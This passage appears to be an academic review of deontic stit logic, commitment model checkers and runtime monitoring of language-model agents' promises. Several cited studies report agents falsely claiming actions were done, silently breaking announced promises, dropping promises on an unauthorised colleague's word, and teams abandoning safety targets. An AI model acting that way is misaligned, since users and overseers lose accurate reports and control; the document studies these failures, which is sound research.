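On the four-state MDP, the second duty reduces the agent's value by 1.07, or about 1.5 per cent of what it could get under the first. On the six-state MDP, the algorithm can stop at a policy with only a third of the best value. Letting it sometimes pick a permitted action at random, even if the reward falls, helped it escape such policies. But for the hazard duty, it found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. Each case took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop. The experiments show that the method can work on tiny examples, but they don't test it on promises, deadlines or social norms.

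### Is the best policy a duty?

In both the car logic and the learning logic, a duty is whatever the optimal choices guarantee. This makes some accidental features of good behaviour obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that if a car's optimal choices happen to limit its motor's energy use, the car has a duty to limit that use.

A mistaken reward also produces mistaken duties. Suppose A's designers reward it for marking reports as filed, and marking a report is quicker than filing it. A then ought to mark the report as filed without filing it, and reporting honestly that it hasn't been filed would violate that duty.

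Promises have a similar problem. If the rewards don't depend on whether A has promised, promising doesn't change A's duties. The designers could record the promise in the state and subtract, say, 5 for breaking it. But then A ought to break the promise whenever doing so earns more than 5 in other rewards. A user who accepts a promise usually expects more than for A to weigh it against other rewards.

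In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply in effect that this is a reason to use the logic. Any reward function has hidden values, and checking makes them explicit. For example, a designer could discover that a car has learned to put others at risk to protect its passengers. Since a system may have thousands of trivial duties, they also built a search that learns from a person's feedback which ones are interesting. This is a good defence of the method as an audit, but the audit reveals what the agent is trying to achieve, and calling that the agent's duty seems misleading.

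Makarova and Abbas go further by separating the agent's task, which has a reward, from its duty, which is a formula given in advance. A promise can then be a constraint that no amount of reward outweighs. In stit theory, though, the duty should come from its own value function, and they admit that this is circular, because the natural criterion for deciding which histories have the highest value is the formula that the values were supposed to justify. They conclude that a separate value function for duties seems unnecessary, although this goes against the premise that duties derive from values. They mention van Berkel and Lyon's logic as an alternative without values, and their own algorithm would work equally well with it because it uses only the formula.

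Scheutz and Little obtain duties from expert demonstrations instead. Their agent learns from what experts do in a state which actions are obligatory or permitted there. It must then take the obligatory ones, which leaves it fewer possibilities to explore. This avoids relying on the reward, but an expert's habits may not be duties either.

### Checking commitments between programs

Commitment checkers specify who owes what to whom and don't use values. In 2011, *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, by El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, introduced CTLC, which adds commitments to CTL. The *MCMAS-SC model checker*, available on SourceForge, checks CTLC and extends MCMAS, a standard tool for multi-agent systems.

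El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2017) add conditions and deadlines to commitments in *Model Checking Real-Time Conditional Commitment Logic using Transformation*. Their tool translates the commitments into ordinary CTL with time limits and passes the result to the model checker NuSMV. Agent i's commitment to agent j that "if ψ then φ" holds at a state s when φ is true at every accessible next state where ψ is true. A next state is accessible if i's information is unchanged and j has received what i sent. A *strong* commitment also requires ψ to be true at at least one accessible next state.

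This definition makes it hard to express a promise that might be broken. CTL has no plain "will", so A can commit only to the report being inevitable or to it being possible. Suppose m1 is the accessible state after A promises at m0. The report isn't inevitable at m1, so by this definition A isn't committed to delivering it, even though it promised to. A is committed to the report being possible, but that commitment is already fulfilled at m1, before A has done anything.

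The largest test used a protocol in which a buyer requests a price, a seller makes an offer and the buyer accepts. With 66 agents, the system had about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ reachable states, and the whole process took 0.12 seconds on a laptop. Earlier tools of the same kind had handled between four and nine agents. The number of states is less impressive than it looks, because it equals 5²², the number for 22 separate copies of a five-state system with a seller, a buyer and an environment. The properties checked were also weak. One was that the system can reach a state where the seller is committed to delivery being *possible* within three days of the buyer accepting the price, which can hold even if the seller is free not to deliver.

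An aircraft's landing gear was a more demanding case. If the pilot pushes the handle down and leaves it there, the software must lock the gear down and close the doors within 15 seconds. El Menshawy and colleagues wrote this as a commitment from the software to the pilot that the result is inevitable. NuSMV found a counterexample, which they used to correct their model, and all the properties then held. The check usefully showed that the modelled system could fail to produce the result, but a logic of promises should allow the software to be committed even when it can fail.

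Later work extends these checkers. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* adds trust to MCMAS without raising the complexity of model checking above that of CTL. *Model checking agent-based communities against uncertain group commitments and knowledge* uses PRISM, a checker for probabilistic systems, to check group commitments, and tests the method on online shopping and insurance claims.

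### Deadlines, changes and blame

| | Car checker | Constrained learning | Real-time commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | by counting steps | in the language, but the algorithm needs a clock in the state | yes, in steps |
| Changing duties | follow from the values at each moment | require a new run of the algorithm | fulfilment only |
| Several agents | yes, with shared values | one agent and its environment | yes, with a named debtor and creditor |
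| Responsibility | what an agent's choice guarantees | no | who owes what, but no operator for choice |

The car logic works best for duties that arise from a breach. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it overtakes anyway, it has a new duty under the values to return to its lane within two steps. But releasing the car from a duty requires changing the values.

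The 2017 commitment logic leaves withdrawal, release and delegation to future work. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) has operators for creating and cancelling a group's commitments. For example, two people may be jointly committed to coming to a party while a third is not. Its results are proofs that the axioms are sound and complete, so it could be a basis for a checker that handles such changes.

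Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that, in their probabilistic logic, two agents' duties cannot conflict if the agents share one value function. A shared value function suits cars that are all designed to avoid collisions, but not two purchasing agents that have each promised the same painting to a different client, because the logic cannot give both agents a duty to deliver it.

The three approaches also treat a missing report differently. The car logic includes the deliberative stit, so it can distinguish waiting (h4) from trying in vain (h3). On both histories, the commitment logic records only that A has not fulfilled its commitment. In constrained learning, a duty to deliver with probability at least 0.9 applies to the policy as a whole, so a single missing report doesn't show that A violated the duty. The user would need to inspect the policy or collect many reports to find out.

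## Can agents built on language models be held to such formulas?

Makarova and Abbas could build a stit model for a learning agent because its decision process lists every state, action and probability. An agent built on a language model has no such list, makes its promises in ordinary English, and usually leaves only a log of its messages and tool calls.

Suppose an agent A, built on a language model, tells its user U, "Sure, I'll get you the report by three." Before anyone can hold A to this, someone must choose atoms, fix the deadline, identify the debtor and creditor, and pick a formula. A mistake at any step can produce a well-formed formula that U never agreed to.

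### From the sentence to the formula

If A runs only when U writes to it, A may not be running at three, and it may never have been able to keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise *empty* if no execution path open to the agent carries out the promised act in time. In stit terms, A's promise is not empty if ◇F *filed* is true, even if ◇[A]F *filed* is false, so depending on an unreliable server does not make a promise empty.

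In one test, four small open-weight models received 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of replies either made an empty promise or reported an action that hadn't happened. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent of replies, though it also judged the replies. A scheduling tool helped, but the open-weight models still failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it. The test checks only whether a model called the tool, so an agent that promised a report by three and scheduled it for five would pass.

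The atom *filed* must be tied to an event that a program can recognize. A's own message "Report filed" isn't reliable enough, because 8.7 per cent of the open-weight replies were false claims of this kind. A confirmation from the server is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the file contains the right report. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits a policy clause into parts about place, time and the meaning of text, and monitors each separately. The deadline needs a time zone, and someone has to decide whether a report that arrives at exactly three o'clock is on time.

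The debtor and creditor are obvious in a private chat but not in a shared channel. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), current agents have a designated owner but no explicit model of who else they deal with and what they owe each of them.

It is easy to choose the wrong formula without noticing. A's sentence at m1 translates literally as O_A XX *filed*, which forbids A to wait, whereas O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) permits waiting, and a syntax check would accept either formula.

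### How well models translate and reason about duties

No published study appears to translate English into stit formulas or to check a language-model agent's runs against them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the field's dominant specification language. The closest use of stit is probably in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), which defines a "sees to it that" operator and agents' obligations in Isabelle but applies them to legal text.

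The closest translation study uses ATL, the logic of strategies. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts write 1,100 English requirements with their formulas, and tested models on 218 of them. GPT-5.4 translated 69.4 per cent correctly without examples and 85.6 per cent with a few. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.4 per cent after training on 765 of the requirements and their formulas. The best system still got about one requirement in seven wrong. The requirements also state what agents can ensure, not what they are obliged to do.

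Some of the sentences were deliberately ambiguous. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so alone or that they can do so together, and a correct answer had to give a formula for each reading. The same ambiguity matters if A and the server B announce at m2, "We can get you the report by three." ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩X *filed* is true there, because the report is filed if A tries and B is up, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X *filed* and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X *filed* are both false.

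The translations were hard to mark because a correct formula may use different names for its atoms. Aruta and colleagues therefore used language models as judges and compared them with human experts. GPT-5.4 was the best translator but one of the worst judges, because it rejected formulas in which only an atom's name differed.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) has language models express duties in rules that can override one another. The rule *promised* ⇒ [O] *filed* creates A's duty to file, and a stronger rule, *released* ⇒ [P] ¬*filed*, permits A not to file after a release. This form is convenient for promises because the translator doesn't have to list every exception in the first rule.

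Applying rules to facts is also hard for models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks based on American law, which models can answer directly or by writing a Prolog program. On the hardest subsets, the best results were 44.4 per cent on numerical tax questions and a macro-F1 score (an average over the possible answers) of 46.6 on housing law, though newer models may do better.

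A high score on such tests doesn't always mean agreement with deontic stit. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) marks it as wrong to infer "it is obligatory to mail a letter or to burn it" from "it is obligatory to mail a letter". This inference is Ross's puzzle. In deontic stit, O_A permits it, because a choice that guarantees mailing also guarantees mailing or burning.

### Remembering who can cancel

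An agent also has to notice when a promise ends. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, scripted 1,440 episodes in a company chat. In each, the agent has promised a colleague to do something once a condition holds, and in most, someone later tries to cancel the promise. By default, as in Singh's account of release, only the promise's recipient, or someone the recipient has named, can release the agent.

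Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69 per cent of the runs in which the promisee had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway once the condition held. Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, respectively, when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told them to.

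A paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise mostly corrected the larger models, but the small ones still acted on cancelled promises. When the agents kept a ledger of their commitments, however, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out promises after a valid release.

Agents may also break their word because doing so benefits them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in six simple games in which players announce an action and then choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most did so without any sign in their text that they were breaking a promise. But the study covered every combination of announcements, so the figure doesn't show how often agents break promises in ordinary use. An announced move in a game is also closer to a stated intention than to a promise that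 gives someone a right to the action.

### Checking a log

Most log checkers use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which has the operators X, F, G and "until" but no path quantifiers. An LTL formula describes a single history, so a log that contains the right facts can be enough to evaluate it.

Existing logs often lack the information needed to check such formulas. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through a monitor for a richer temporal logic that can handle data and time limits. Their five rules required, for example, an approval before any deletion. In one collection, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The logs in that collection contained no approvals, so the monitor was only flagging risky tools. None of the collections recorded timestamps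 either. Such a log could show that A filed the report after promising it, but not whether A did so by three. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard log format with twelve fields.

Even timestamps may not be enough if only actions produce log entries. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define X as "at the agent's next action". If A promises and then does nothing, there is no next action and no entry can make *time3* true, so a deadline monitor also needs clock ticks.

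Their contracts pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, and an agent whose environment breaks the assumption is not at fault. In the report example, the verdict depends heavily on which pair the modeller writes:

| Contract | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the server is up at m2, the report arrives | kept | excused | violated | excused |
| A tries at m2, with no assumption | kept | kept | violated | violated |

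The first contract excuses A on h5, where A never tried. The second treats h4 and h5 alike, which seems fairer to the server and stricter on A.

A promise without a deadline causes a different problem. A contract requiring that every request eventually get a response stays open while the session lasts and fails if the session ends with a request unanswered, so the end of the session acts as a deadline that nobody agreed to.

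*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends, but checks others before each tool call. In tests of seven models on twelve kinds of workflow, every model did worst at keeping the whole sequence of steps in order. Blocking a call that would break a rule once, with a warning, improved compliance for five of the seven. Blocking calls can stop A from sending unchecked figures but can't make it file a report.

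### One history out of six

Suppose A's log records h4, on which A waited twice while the server was up. A monitor can confirm from the log that the deadline passed without a report, and so record a violation. But it can't establish from the log alone that A saw to the failure at m2, because that also depends on what happens on h5 and h2, which the log doesn't contain.

| Claim about an earlier moment | Can one log prove it? | Can one log refute it? |
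|---|---|---|
| φ happened by the deadline | yes | yes |
| ◇φ: φ was possible | yes, if φ happened | no |
| □φ: φ was settled | no | yes, if φ didn't happen |
| [A]φ: A's choice guaranteed φ | no | yes, if φ didn't happen |
| ◇[A]φ: A could have guaranteed φ | no | no |

A log of h3, for example, refutes the claim that trying guaranteed the report. But no log can show that A could have guaranteed it by filing at m1. At most, if A did file then, the log shows that filing worked once. O_A φ has to come from the norm rather than the log, because permissions are not events.

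*If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) studies how far several runs of the same system can help expose violations. Its example is a rule that a server able to receive a query must not also be able to close the connection. Exposing a violation takes two runs, one beginning with each event, because a single run can begin with only one of them.

Comparing runs to learn what was possible at a given moment is less reliable for later moments, because two runs with the same record so far may have reached different states. If A tries in one run and the report arrives, and A waits in another, the two runs show that A had both options at m2 and that the report was possible there, provided both runs passed through m2. If the server had silently crashed at time 1 in the second run, that run passed through a different moment, at which the report was already impossible.

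### Running the agent again

An engineer who can save and restore the state of a run can explore some of the missing branches. At m2 on h4, the engineer would replace "wait" with "try" and let the agent continue, which samples histories from another choice cell. Repeating "wait" samples the cell that A chose.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses of failed agent runs in a simulated back office. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues from there five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the agent's own action is repeated instead. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

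A good score shows that another action would probably have helped, which is weaker than ◇[A]φ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five successes out of five are still compatible with a 45 per cent chance of failure on each run. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row, and no number of runs can prove that success is guaranteed.

The result also depends on what the engineer holds fixed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in a simulation whose tools sometimes fail at random. Although the saved data matched exactly, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent. The saved data omitted the position in the random-number sequence, and when they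 restored that too, all 24 continuations matched.

In the report example, omitting it would mean drawing the server's state at m2 again. On h5, the server was down, so trying wouldn't have helped, but a rerun with a new draw may well succeed. The engineer has to decide which comparison responsibility depends on.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent's decisions many times and locates the cause of a failure at the latest step where rerunning the decision still changes the outcome. This measures what the agent would do rather than what it can do. If A waits at m2 every time, rerunning that decision changes nothing, although A was free to try. The tool can also force a chosen action, which comes closer to testing ability. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as one that sends a report to a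 customer.

Repeated runs matter most for tasks with deadlines. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6 per cent of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs, and the variation was concentrated in tasks that depend on timing.

### Giving a duty to one agent or to all

When several agents work together, someone has to decide which of them has the duty. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. In deontic stit, duties to meet both targets would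 be inconsistent, so the study measured which target the agents gave up.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix a harm they had found. Adjusting statistically for whether agents tested, discovered harm and attempted a fix removed 84 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On a second task, recommending news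 articles, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and should fix problems in any module, didn't close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though results varied across models. Naming a lead and also having the manager write a safety document for the whole team worked most reliably.

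Deontic stit would not predict this. If every coder has the duty O_i *safe*, the lead has it too, so giving the duty to everyone is logically at least as strong as giving it to one agent. The logic specifies which choices comply, not which instructions a language model will act on. The lead's authority has a formal counterpart in ◇[i] *safe*, the ability that a duty presupposes.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao's formal notion of diffusion doesn't predict the result either. That notion concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, whereas the experiment measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Naming a lead can change that behaviour even if the other coders can still edit every file.

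The experiment suggests that the duty to file the promised report should go to one agent with access to everything it needs, not to A and a backup program jointly. But all the teams ran on Anthropic's models, and in both programming tasks the safety target conflicted with a business target, whereas a promise to file a report may not involve such a conflict.
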